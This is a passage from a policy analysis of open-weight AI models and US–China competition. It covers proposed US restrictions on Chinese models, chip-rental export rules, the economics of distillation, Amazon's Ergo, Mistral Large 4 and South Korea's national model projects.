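| **Use restriction:** a ban, an Entity List entry or liability for hosts | Loses American customers, but its weights stay online | Lose a cheap model, or use it at legal risk | Keep K3 | China restricts American products, and Moonshot concentrates on other markets |
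| **Input control:** limits on chips and rented computing | Trains and serves its next models more slowly; K3 is unaffected | Keep K3, but may get weaker Chinese models later | The same, and some data centres need licences | Chinese firms use more domestic chips and publish more weights for others to host |
| **Safeguards against distillation** | Must find or make other training data | Face tighter limits on American closed models | Face the same limits | Moonshot does more of its own research or learns from other models |
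| **Publishing American alternatives** | Loses some users, but can study the new models | Get another free model | Get it too | Moonshot publishes something better or cheaper |

Only the use restriction applies to K3 itself. The input control and the safeguards affect later models, and an American alternative competes with K3 but leaves it available.

### Ways to restrict use

Restrictions short of an outright ban were also under discussion. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials were weighing security warnings and limits on government purchases, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official now at OpenAI, suggested that the administration might create a soft ban through regulatory uncertainty. Francis thinks this could work on large companies, which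 have to worry about lawyers and regulators, even though nobody can stop people from downloading the files.

In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. A listing mainly restricts what a laboratory can buy, although ChinaTechNews describes it as a way to cut off American access to the laboratory's technology. It might frighten some users away, but it doesn't ban them from using published weights. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and the version that Hugging Face ran had come from Nvidia.

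Making hosts liable for harm would probably reduce use of K3 more. Few American companies can run the model themselves, so most would need a cloud provider. If providers had to pay for damage done by the Chinese models they hosted, many would drop them. The government could enforce such a rule against a few dozen hosts more easily than it could search private servers. Start-ups would lose access, while companies that could afford their own hardware would keep it.

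### The case for restriction

A joint report in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China makes the fullest official argument for acting. It compares Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. An AI model could be harder to remove, because companies modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

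The committees fear that Chinese developers will raise prices once companies depend on their models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

The threat of being cut off is weaker with published weights than with a service. Moonshot can withhold its next model or charge for it, but a company that has K3 can keep using it. The company would be stuck with an ageing model, as companies that had built on Llama were when Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private. That would harm the company much less than losing the model overnight. How much it matters depends on whether the company can switch to another open model without months of work.

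The committees also warn that Chinese models installed by companies can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Companies reply that they control the machines the models run on. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, told Reuters it runs its Chinese models only through American providers. Thomson Reuters says it substantially retrained the Qwen model it uses.

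Running a model on an American server keeps customers' data away from the model's developer, but it doesn't remove flaws or biases that training put into the weights, and retraining might not either. This is a stronger reason to restrict Chinese models in power stations or defence software than at a travel company's help desk.

The committees also cite the hacking of several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These attacks are better evidence of harm than a laboratory test, but they give little support to a use restriction, because a rule that stopped American companies from using DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker.

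Like Burns, Francis worries that free Chinese models will take away the income that pays for American laboratories' next models. He also argues that this income should be protected because the armed forces increasingly rely on the same laboratories' models.

The cost would fall on American companies that now buy the cheaper model. The Brookings commentary compares a ban to the tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs left American drivers with higher prices and less choice and slowed American innovation, while Chinese carmakers took over markets elsewhere. Brookings also expects bans to provoke retaliation. But a country can stop cars at a port, while a ban on model weights would be easier to evade. A ban would therefore protect American firms less than a tariff does and mostly burden companies that obey the law.

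### The industry letters

Two groups of companies wrote letters opposing restrictions while the White House was deciding whether to impose them. Zhang Ying (2026) explains, in Chinese, how the letters differ.

The Little Tech Association, which represents small technology companies, sent its letter to Kratsios's office on 22 July with 179 signatories. It said that nearly half of the start-ups it had surveyed ran their products on Chinese open-weight models. It argued that a ban would act as an "intelligence tax" by raising costs and protecting established firms. The association accepted that giving models away was a competitive strategy for China. It concluded that the United States needed good open models of its own and should keep access to Chinese ones in the meantime. It wanted safeguards to depend on a model's abilities, its users and how they deploy it, rather than on its origin.

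Other figures suggest heavy use of Chinese models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80% of the start-ups that pitched to his firm and used open models had built on Chinese ones. Each week from early February to the summer, Chinese models accounted for between 30% and 46% of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter. These start-ups and OpenRouter customers probably use open models more than American business as a whole does.

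The House committees could use the same figures to argue the opposite. If half of these start-ups would be in trouble without Chinese models, they already have the dependence the committees want to prevent. The letter gives a good reason not to impose a sudden ban, but much less reason to let that dependence grow.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the larger companies' letter, came out on 24 July. Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. According to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026), none of the 25 sold access to a leading closed model. By 28 July the letter had 133 signatories, including OpenAI. The August version had more than 200, including Google and Amazon but still not Anthropic.

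OpenAI and Google signed the letter, which makes it less likely that the first list reflects a split between companies that sell models and companies that sell the chips, servers and software to run them. They gave up little by signing, because the letter never mentions China. It opposes prohibiting open weights and "premature restrictions on open models", so a company could sign it and still support a rule aimed only at Chinese developers. Zhang reads the letter this way, as a warning against setting a precedent that could later hurt American open models.

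The letter also defends distillation as a common way to improve and test models. It acknowledges that unlawful extraction from closed models is a problem, but calls for targeted laws and contracts to deal with it. Zhang suggests that this passage explains why OpenAI signed late and Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic's public disagreement was also about misuse.

### What the government had decided by December

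By early December 2026 the United States had not banned American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was still considering a ban in late August. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the government might impose sanctions for such copying, but Reuters reported on 20 November that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies.

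Officials were then discussing the milder idea of requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Disclosure would cost little and help customers who care where a model comes from. It would also put pressure on companies such as Airbnb without giving Beijing a ban to retaliate against. Reuters had found in September that the government was also using a Chinese model, with a federal website relying on one from Alibaba to search proposed regulations.

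The House committees grouped their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. Their plan doesn't centre on a ban either.

The Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List on 25 November because of chips, not models. Six belong to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based group, and the seventh is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users but did not state that they had already done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points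 out.

### The November rule on rented chips

The government's main action was to restrict access to computing power, an input to AI development. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and closes much of the gap left by the bureau's earlier position that renting out computing was not an export. Under that position, a data centre in Southeast Asia could buy American chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet, even if nobody could lawfully ship that company the same chips.

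Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers supply to foreign subsidiaries of such companies. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

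"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

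A rough calculation shows what a company could do just below the limit. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumed figure, it needed about

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

If each H200 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 of them would take about two years to train a competitive model. The same chips could run eleven copies of K3, at the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends. The limit is therefore enough to run a modest service but not to train such a model quickly.

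The dates matter for judging its effects:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence to continue |

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally removes most of the 2025 diffusion rule, including the control on the closed weights of American models, while tightening the control on what Chinese developers can rent.

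If Kratsios was right about Thailand, this rule is a better-aimed response to K3 than a use restriction. American companies can still use K3, and Moonshot will find it harder to train a successor abroad. But scarce chips already give Moonshot a reason to publish its weights, and the rule strengthens that reason. It limits the computing power Moonshot can rent to serve foreign customers, while American and European hosts can run the published weights for their own customers without that limit.

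Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model are reportedly late, but the timing gives little reason to think the rule caused the delays. Less than three weeks after the rule took effect, data centres that already served Chinese companies still had more than two months to get a licence. Training a large model takes months, so for any model due in late 2026, the companies should have had most of the computing power in place before the rule existed.

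The rule could still have contributed. A data centre might have cut off a Chinese customer early to avoid trouble, or a developer might have put off a training run because it expected to lose access. Technical problems, a shortage of chips inside China and the possible limits on foreign access that Chinese officials had discussed could also delay a release. Attributing a delay to the rule would require evidence that a developer lost rented computing it had planned to use. A slowdown after February among firms that rent abroad, but not among firms with enough chips at home, would be much more convincing evidence.

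### How copying changes the leader's choices

A laboratory that trains a model to solve hard problems must pay for many failed attempts and find out which methods work. Distillation lets a follower avoid part of that cost by training on the leading model's finished answers. The follower still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start with.

Following quickly reduces what the leader can earn. Suppose that a new model costs $10 billion to develop and stays useful for 12 months. After the cost of serving customers, it earns $1.5 billion a month until a free substitute appears and $0.5 billion a month afterwards. If the substitute arrives after L months, the leader's profit in billions is

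1.5L + 0.5(12 − L) − 10 = L − 4

The leader makes $4 billion if it has eight months to itself, breaks even with four and loses $2 billion with two. If it expects only two months, it won't build the model unless it has another reason to, such as keeping customers for its other products.

It could instead limit access, by selling only to vetted customers or hiding more of the model's reasoning. Suppose that this reduces income by a fifth but delays the substitute. The profit is then 0.8L − 5.2:

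| Months before a free substitute | Profit with open sales | Profit with limited access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$2.0 billion | −$3.6 billion |
| 4 | $0 | −$2.0 billion |
| 8 | $4.0 billion | $1.2 billion |

Limiting access is never worthwhile if it doesn't delay the substitute. If the substitute would otherwise arrive after two months, the limits must delay it to more than four months to be worthwhile; if after four, to more than six and a half. So a leader should accept lost sales only if rivals rely heavily on distillation to catch up.

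Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some reason to doubt that it is. Anthropic offered the full Mythos models only to the government and selected security customers, so a Chinese developer could not easily have trained on Mythos 5's answers. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests about five months later, within the usual lag. Moonshot might have learned from other closed models, and the tests were narrow, but restricting access to one model doesn't seem to have lengthened the lag much.

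Anthropic has continued to add safeguards. According to Zhou, after reporting industrial-scale distillation attempts in October, the company stopped users from editing the record of earlier exchanges with Claude and separated its models from each other more strictly. These measures have much smaller drawbacks than withholding a model, although developers who edited that record for ordinary reasons lose some flexibility. The measures are worth having even if they delay a rival by only a few weeks.

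Francis doubts that safeguards are enough, since anyone may learn from a model that is on sale. He asks whether Anthropic should sell its next model at all. He proposes that the government pay for the strongest models and keep them for itself and its partners, while the public gets weaker versions. In the example, a $2 billion subsidy would make it worthwhile to build a model that faces a free substitute after two months. His plan would also turn an industry that serves millions of businesses into something more like a weapons supplier. Francis admits that none of this may be necessary, because customers may keep paying more for American models. The growth in sales after R1, described earlier, supports that view so far.

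If Moonshot relies on answers from American models, its position also has a weakness, because it needs American laboratories to keep building better models and selling access to them. Publishing a close substitute reduces the income that pays for the next model. A follower with its own research and enough chips doesn't have this problem. Controls on chips could therefore make Chinese developers more dependent on distillation, and safeguards against distillation could make them want more chips, so the two measures are likely to work better together than separately.

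American developers have also learned from Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its Cursor programming tool, on a version of Kimi, and Thinking Machines Lab reportedly trained its open-weight model Inkling with help from Kimi 2.5. Moonshot had published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing. However, permission makes no difference to the cost of catching up.

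### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released the weights of Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo on its cloud service Bedrock, compared with the $3 and $15 Moonshot had charged for K3. Customers can also download Ergo from Hugging Face and run it themselves (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

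Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro on twelve tests. These five show the pattern:

| Test | Type | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE, programming | Amazon's own, private | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, long tasks | Amazon's own, private | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE, programming | Public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work | Public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
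| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of nine public ones. Private tests are usually the better guide, but these come from Amazon's own businesses, and Amazon built Ergo for that sort of work. For an outside buyer, Ergo is probably a good substitute for K3.1 Pro in programming and a weaker one in science. Both models also scored far below Opus 5.5 on the private tests, a gap that does not appear on DeepSWE.

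Amazon formed the team that built Ergo about eleven months earlier, well before Moonshot announced K3, so the model is not simply an answer to K3. Amazon also has a commercial reason to publish, similar to Alibaba's. It rents out computing and designed Ergo to run well on its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easy the model will be to run elsewhere at first. Free weights that work best in Amazon's data centres can bring in customers even if the model itself earns little.

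Amazon also gives away little in its race with Moonshot by releasing Ergo, because Moonshot's model is ahead on most public tests. A leading closed laboratory would give away much more by publishing its best model. Amazon is therefore a more likely source of American open weights than Anthropic, as Mladenovic and colleagues' model would suggest.

Ergo also changes the case for a ban. Amazon puts the average cost of one of its private programming tasks at $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with K3.1 Pro, so a programmer forced to give up the Chinese model could now switch to an American one without paying much more. But many would move to Ergo rather than to Claude or GPT, so a ban would bring the closed laboratories less of the income that Francis wants to protect.

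## Countries that build on other countries' models

An American company that gave up Kimi K3 could switch to an American model such as Claude, GPT or Ergo. Most other countries have no strong model of their own, because nearly all the best ones come from the United States and China. Their governments can pay to train a national model, adapt a foreign developer's published weights, rent a closed model, or combine these approaches.

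Just Security expects most governments to build on open models because they will never have the resources to train a leading one. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for a project with Austria's defence ministry, Späth (2026) argues that there are two separate contests: the United States and China are racing to be first, while other countries can get AI that is good enough without a leading model of their own, as long as open-weight models keep catching up within months. Späth thinks these countries can only choose among forms of "managed dependency", because none of them can control every layer from chips to models. Späth also thinks many of them waste money on a race they can't win.

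### Build, adapt or rent

All the numbers in this example are invented. A national model is worth 10 to a country and costs 6 to build, for a net value of 4. Adapting a published model gives 7 and costs 1, for a net value of 6. If foreign developers stop publishing, the downloaded weights still work but fall further behind, so their value drops to 3 and the net value to 2. If p is the chance that releases stop, adapting is worth on average

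6(1 − p) + 2p = 6 − 4p

Building is better when 4 is more than 6 − 4p, which happens when p is above one half.

The free model makes building a national model a worse investment. If the country had no model to adapt or rent, it would gain 4 by building. If it can adapt the free model and p is one quarter, it gains 5 by adapting, so building leaves it 1 worse off than adapting.

The choice also depends on the quality of the national model. If it is worth V instead of 10, building is the better choice only when V is above 12 − 4p. Even if releases were certain to stop, V would have to exceed 8, which is more than the free model is worth today. A country therefore needs another reason to build a model that only matches a free one, such as training engineers or meeting its army's need to know exactly how the model was made.

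The risk in renting a closed model is that the supplier may cut the country off, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. Suppose that the best closed model is worth 11 and costs 3, and let q be the chance of a cutoff. After a cutoff, the country would be left with nothing unless it could move its services to the downloaded weights of a free model. Moving in a hurry would give it only 3 instead of the usual 6.

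| | Net value if foreign supply continues | If it stops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Adapt** | 6 | 2 | 6 − 4p |
| **Adapt, and keep a training team** | 5 | 4 | 5 − p |
| **Rent, with no free model** | 8 | 0 | 8 − 8q |
| **Rent, with a free model in reserve** | 8 | 3 | 8 − 5q |

When free weights are available, q has to be above 80%, rather than 50%, for building a national model to be better than renting one. A free model can therefore weaken the case for a national one even in a country that never downloads it.

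The third row is a compromise in which the country adapts foreign weights and spends 1 more on a team that could train a model if it had to. If releases stop, the team keeps the value at 6 instead of 3. This beats adapting alone when p is above one third, and it beats building unless releases are certain to stop. These results assume that a team that has never trained a large model could do so in time, which is doubtful.

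The chance that releases stop also depends on how many countries they come from. If there is one publisher and a 60% chance that it stops, building has a higher expected payoff than simply adapting (4 versus 3.6). If there are two publishers, each with a 60% chance of stopping and deciding independently, the chance that both stop is 36%, and simply adapting has the higher expected payoff (about 4.6 versus 4). But Beijing could restrict all Chinese developers at once, so another Chinese publisher adds less security than one in a different country.

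### France and Mistral Large 4

The strongest candidate for that third source is Mistral, a private company in Paris that governments have invested in. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, it raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung led the round, and other investors included Nvidia, Luxembourg and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank.

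Mistral trained its Large 4 model from scratch rather than adapting Chinese or American weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in Mistral's own European data centres. The model was trained on more than 160 languages, including every official EU language.

Those figures come to about 5.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 an hour, the computing would have cost about $23 million, not counting failed experiments, data, salaries or later reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. That is a small part of €3 billion. Most of the expense of building a national model probably comes from staying competitive long enough to train the next few.

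Mistral opened a preview on 6 October and tested it for three weeks. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that selected developers, security firms and government agencies received a version with fewer restrictions and more hacking-related features than the public one. This access resembles the defender-first access in Commey's model, but it was far shorter than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues found best in their main example.

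Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. Extra training had raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, from 28% to 41%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, compares this with 40% for GLM-5.3 and 21% for Kimi K3. Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding.

It probably lost that position six days later, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon reported a score of 63% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same test, though the settings may have differed. On a broad index of defensive security work, Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 at 51%, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56% and 57%, although Mistral presents it as a leader in that field. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 64% of the time, but to the closed model Claude Opus 5.5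 only 22% of the time.

Large 4 is still useful to a government that wants to avoid both Chinese weights and American services. It is roughly as good as the Chinese open-weight models of the preceding months. A compressed version runs on four Nvidia chips, compared with the 64 that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so a single ministry could afford to host it.

France still depends on American hardware. If the US government blocked sales of Nvidia chips to France, Mistral could keep running its Large 4 model on chips already installed, but it would struggle to train a competitive successor.

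Other European countries benefit from Mistral's weights without paying for them, so they have less reason to build their own models. Each country would therefore prefer that another one paid. Sharing the cost would avoid this problem, and Luxembourg's investment is a small step toward doing so.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea chose to build its own model. In June 2025 its government began a competition among five teams to produce one that performed at least 95% as well as the world's best. The teams couldn't adapt a foreign model, because the science ministry's guidance, according to Digital Today, required them to do everything from design to the main training themselves.

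In January 2026 the government removed one of the favourites under that rule: Naver, which runs the country's largest search site. Naver had passed the benchmark test, but its model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, as Digital Today reported. A vision encoder is a separate network that turns images into numbers the language model can use.

The rule did little to protect South Korea from losing access to foreign models, because Alibaba couldn't take back an encoder that Naver had already downloaded. It makes more sense as a way to ensure that Korean engineers learn to build every part, or to keep out flaws that a foreign developer might have left in the weights.

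The second round, in August, cut the field to three. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the ministry's scores:

| Team | Benchmarks (out of 40) | Experts (out of 35) | Users (out of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

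Motif, a start-up that had joined after the first round, was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results. On one international index, its model scored 47 and the others scored between 31 and 37 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). It was eliminated mainly because users gave it low marks. Giving user ratings that much weight is reasonable when choosing a model for public services, but odd if the goal is to come within 5% of the world's best.

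By then the project's goal was becoming less ambitious. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the project aimed to bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials blamed the pace of progress abroad, especially since Anthropic's Mythos. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon disagreed. He pointed out that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and said "What was lacking was our strategy," according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

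The government responded by adding a second, much larger project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion, in a model that can compete with China's best open ones. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 Nvidia chips and 0.8 trillion would buy training data. Participating companies would have to match the state's money, and the state would hold shares so that the public could benefit from any profits. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that this comes on top of 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in the 2027 budget.

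The original contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027 and more emphasis on models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both projects are needed. If the new project succeeds, he says, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the weaker one. Bae answers that many industrial tasks don't need the strongest model and that cost, speed and security matter too. But a free Chinese model or Mistral's could also do many of those tasks, so his argument supports adapting an existing model as much as building a new one.

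The larger project has a better justification. Bae warned that the gap between countries with the most advanced AI and those without it could become much wider, and the ministry cites national security. A six-month-old model is still useful for office work, but a cyber defender whose model is six months behind the attacker's could miss flaws that the attacker finds. Späth's claim that other states can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building it is therefore stronger for civilian services than for defence.

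Timing seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. South Korea plans to buy two and a half times as many chips as Mistral used, and of a newer type. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, concluded from the contest that training a decent model from scratch "may be cheaper than most think". But the new project starts only in March 2027, and the competitors it is aiming at will have advanced by the time it finishes.

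The contest has at least produced teams that can train large models, which the compromise in the worked example requires. The Korea Times (2026) reports that in September the ministry chose a group led by Naver, which had been disqualified from the contest, to build a national model for cybersecurity. Thailand had also paid Naver to develop a Thai model, according to Money Today (2026). South Korea can therefore supply countries that would rather not depend on either superpower, even if its models trail the best free ones.

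### What a country still needs after the download

Most countries that want their own model start from someone else's weights. Singapore's national programme built on Alibaba's Qwen3, and Sharma writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately mixed Chinese and American bases. Whether this makes a country independent is in dispute.

The argument that open weights make a country less dependent on a foreign developer rests on the fact that a ministry can keep using the model file whatever the developer does later. Sharma accepts this but argues that dependence arises in everything around the file, and she compares it with the way China sold telephone networks.

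In 2006, for example, the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, without the economic reforms that Western lenders wanted. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia came to rely on ZTE, and it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it was released in spring 2026. If Chinese models come to run best on Chinese chips, countries that adopt the models will have a reason to buy the chips. For now this is only a possibility, because moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days, according to Sharma.

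Many countries lack the data centres to run a large model, so they rent them. The host may be Chinese or American. Huawei, for example, opened a cloud region in Egypt alongside an Arabic language model, while Sharma notes that African national AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. A country that uses Chinese weights therefore doesn't necessarily use a Chinese host.

Sharma considers the next release the most important source of power, because a country that relies on new versions has to keep returning to the supplier. This is p in the worked example. How much power it gives the supplier depends on how hard it is to switch, and here the comparison with telephone networks is weak. Replacing network equipment means sending crews to thousands of masts, while replacing a model means repeating the adaptation on another base, which takes money and skilled people but no construction.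 Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow" and says that a ministry able to retrain on an American model next quarter is merely a customer.

**Political content.** China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or repeated the government's position. Retraining can remove some of this behaviour, and the American company Perplexity published a retrained version of R1 in February 2025. But retraining works best on topics that someone thought to check. A slight slant in how a model summarises a border dispute would be harder to notice than a refusal, and the risk is greater for a school system that uses the model for history lessons than for a bank that uses it to write software.

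### Whether China has gained influence

Chinese models have spread. Just Security counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and argues that the country whose models others build on will gain lasting influence over standards and security. This is a forecast, and Just Security gives no example of it happening so far. Sharma doesn't describe any government that changed a policy to keep its access to a Chinese model either.

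In her clearest example of pressure, Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day amid American objections. The United States had leverage because Malaysia also wanted American chips and trade. The United States also ordered the June 2026 suspension, and China couldn't impose a similar one on anyone who already holds a model's weights.

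Open weights may therefore bring China goodwill and familiarity more easily than power over particular decisions. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, and engineers who learn on Chinese tools may keep choosing them. Such influence would take years to appear, so its absence by late 2026 is weak evidence against it.

Download counts can't show whether adopting Chinese models makes a country more reliant on other Chinese technology, because it can run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an American data centre. A better test would be whether governments that adopted Chinese weights later bought more Chinese chips and cloud services than similar governments that didn't. Sharma suggests watching whether Southeast Asian developers keep mixing Chinese and American base models. If they stopped because switching had become too expensive, Beijing's control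 over the next release would matter much more.

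## Whether the United States and China could both hold back their models

Countries that build on Chinese weights rely on Beijing to keep allowing new releases. In the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met leading AI firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The leading American laboratories already keep their best models closed. If Beijing closed China's too, the two countries would be withholding nearly all of the world's strongest models, even without an agreement.

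### What Beijing had decided by December

The officials discussed limits on both closed and open models. They also considered making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear that they would come into force.

Other measures that year kept Chinese AI at home. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. In June the government tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. Protecting national technology is a different aim from keeping a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, because a model that Beijing withheld from foreigners could still be on sale throughout China.

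Nine days after the report of the talks, Xi urged countries to encourage open source in his Shanghai speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in mid-August that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness with keeping AI secure and controllable, though some observers thought the speech had settled the question. Webster notes that openness was the first of the speech's four points and that security and control were the second. The wording on open source also dates from China's 2017 AI plan, before modern language models existed.

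There is no good evidence that Beijing had decided by early December either. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so no ban was stopping releases of models that capable. Webster argues that Beijing could have blocked earlier releases such as Kimi K3 and must therefore have found their risks acceptable. The same reasoning applies to K3.1 Pro, but it doesn't show what officials would do about a stronger model, and the July talks were partly about unreleased models.

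Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind. Chinese internet users have to verify their identities, the state watches the main platforms closely, and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is a more likely trigger. The Straits Times reported that officials were already worried Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. That gives China a reason to build its own equivalent but not publish the weights, which anyone could use against Chinese networks.

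### Whether a laggard closes its models when it catches up

In the race model of Mladenovic and colleagues, leaders tend to close their AI models and laggards tend to open them. This suggests that Chinese firms will close theirs as they catch up, because a release by a firm near the front gives its rivals more to learn from. Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy, gives a different reason China might hold back its models. He told the *South China Morning Post* that as open-weight models approach the risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release (Shen 2026).

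These predictions could differ. A firm protecting its lead would withhold even a harmless model if rivals could profit from it, while a government worried about attacks would withhold a dangerous model even if its country were still behind.

There is little evidence so far. OpenAI published no open-weight language models between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, while it was becoming a leader, so its history fits the first prediction. Meta's history doesn't, because Meta withheld Muse Spark while it was behind. China hasn't yet provided a proper test, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 64 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's index when it came out. Moonshot did publish the model even though it matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, which counts against Witzke's prediction, but AISI didn't report that result until December.

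A shift to holding models back might also be hard to spot. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai already keep some models closed, so any of them could go on publishing weights while withholding its best work. An early sign would be a growing gap between the best model a Chinese firm hosts and the best one it publishes.

American chip controls make holding back models less attractive to China, because a Chinese firm without enough chips to serve customers worldwide would lose the goodwill that releasing a model brings and gain little in return.

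### How one developer can undo the restraint of the rest

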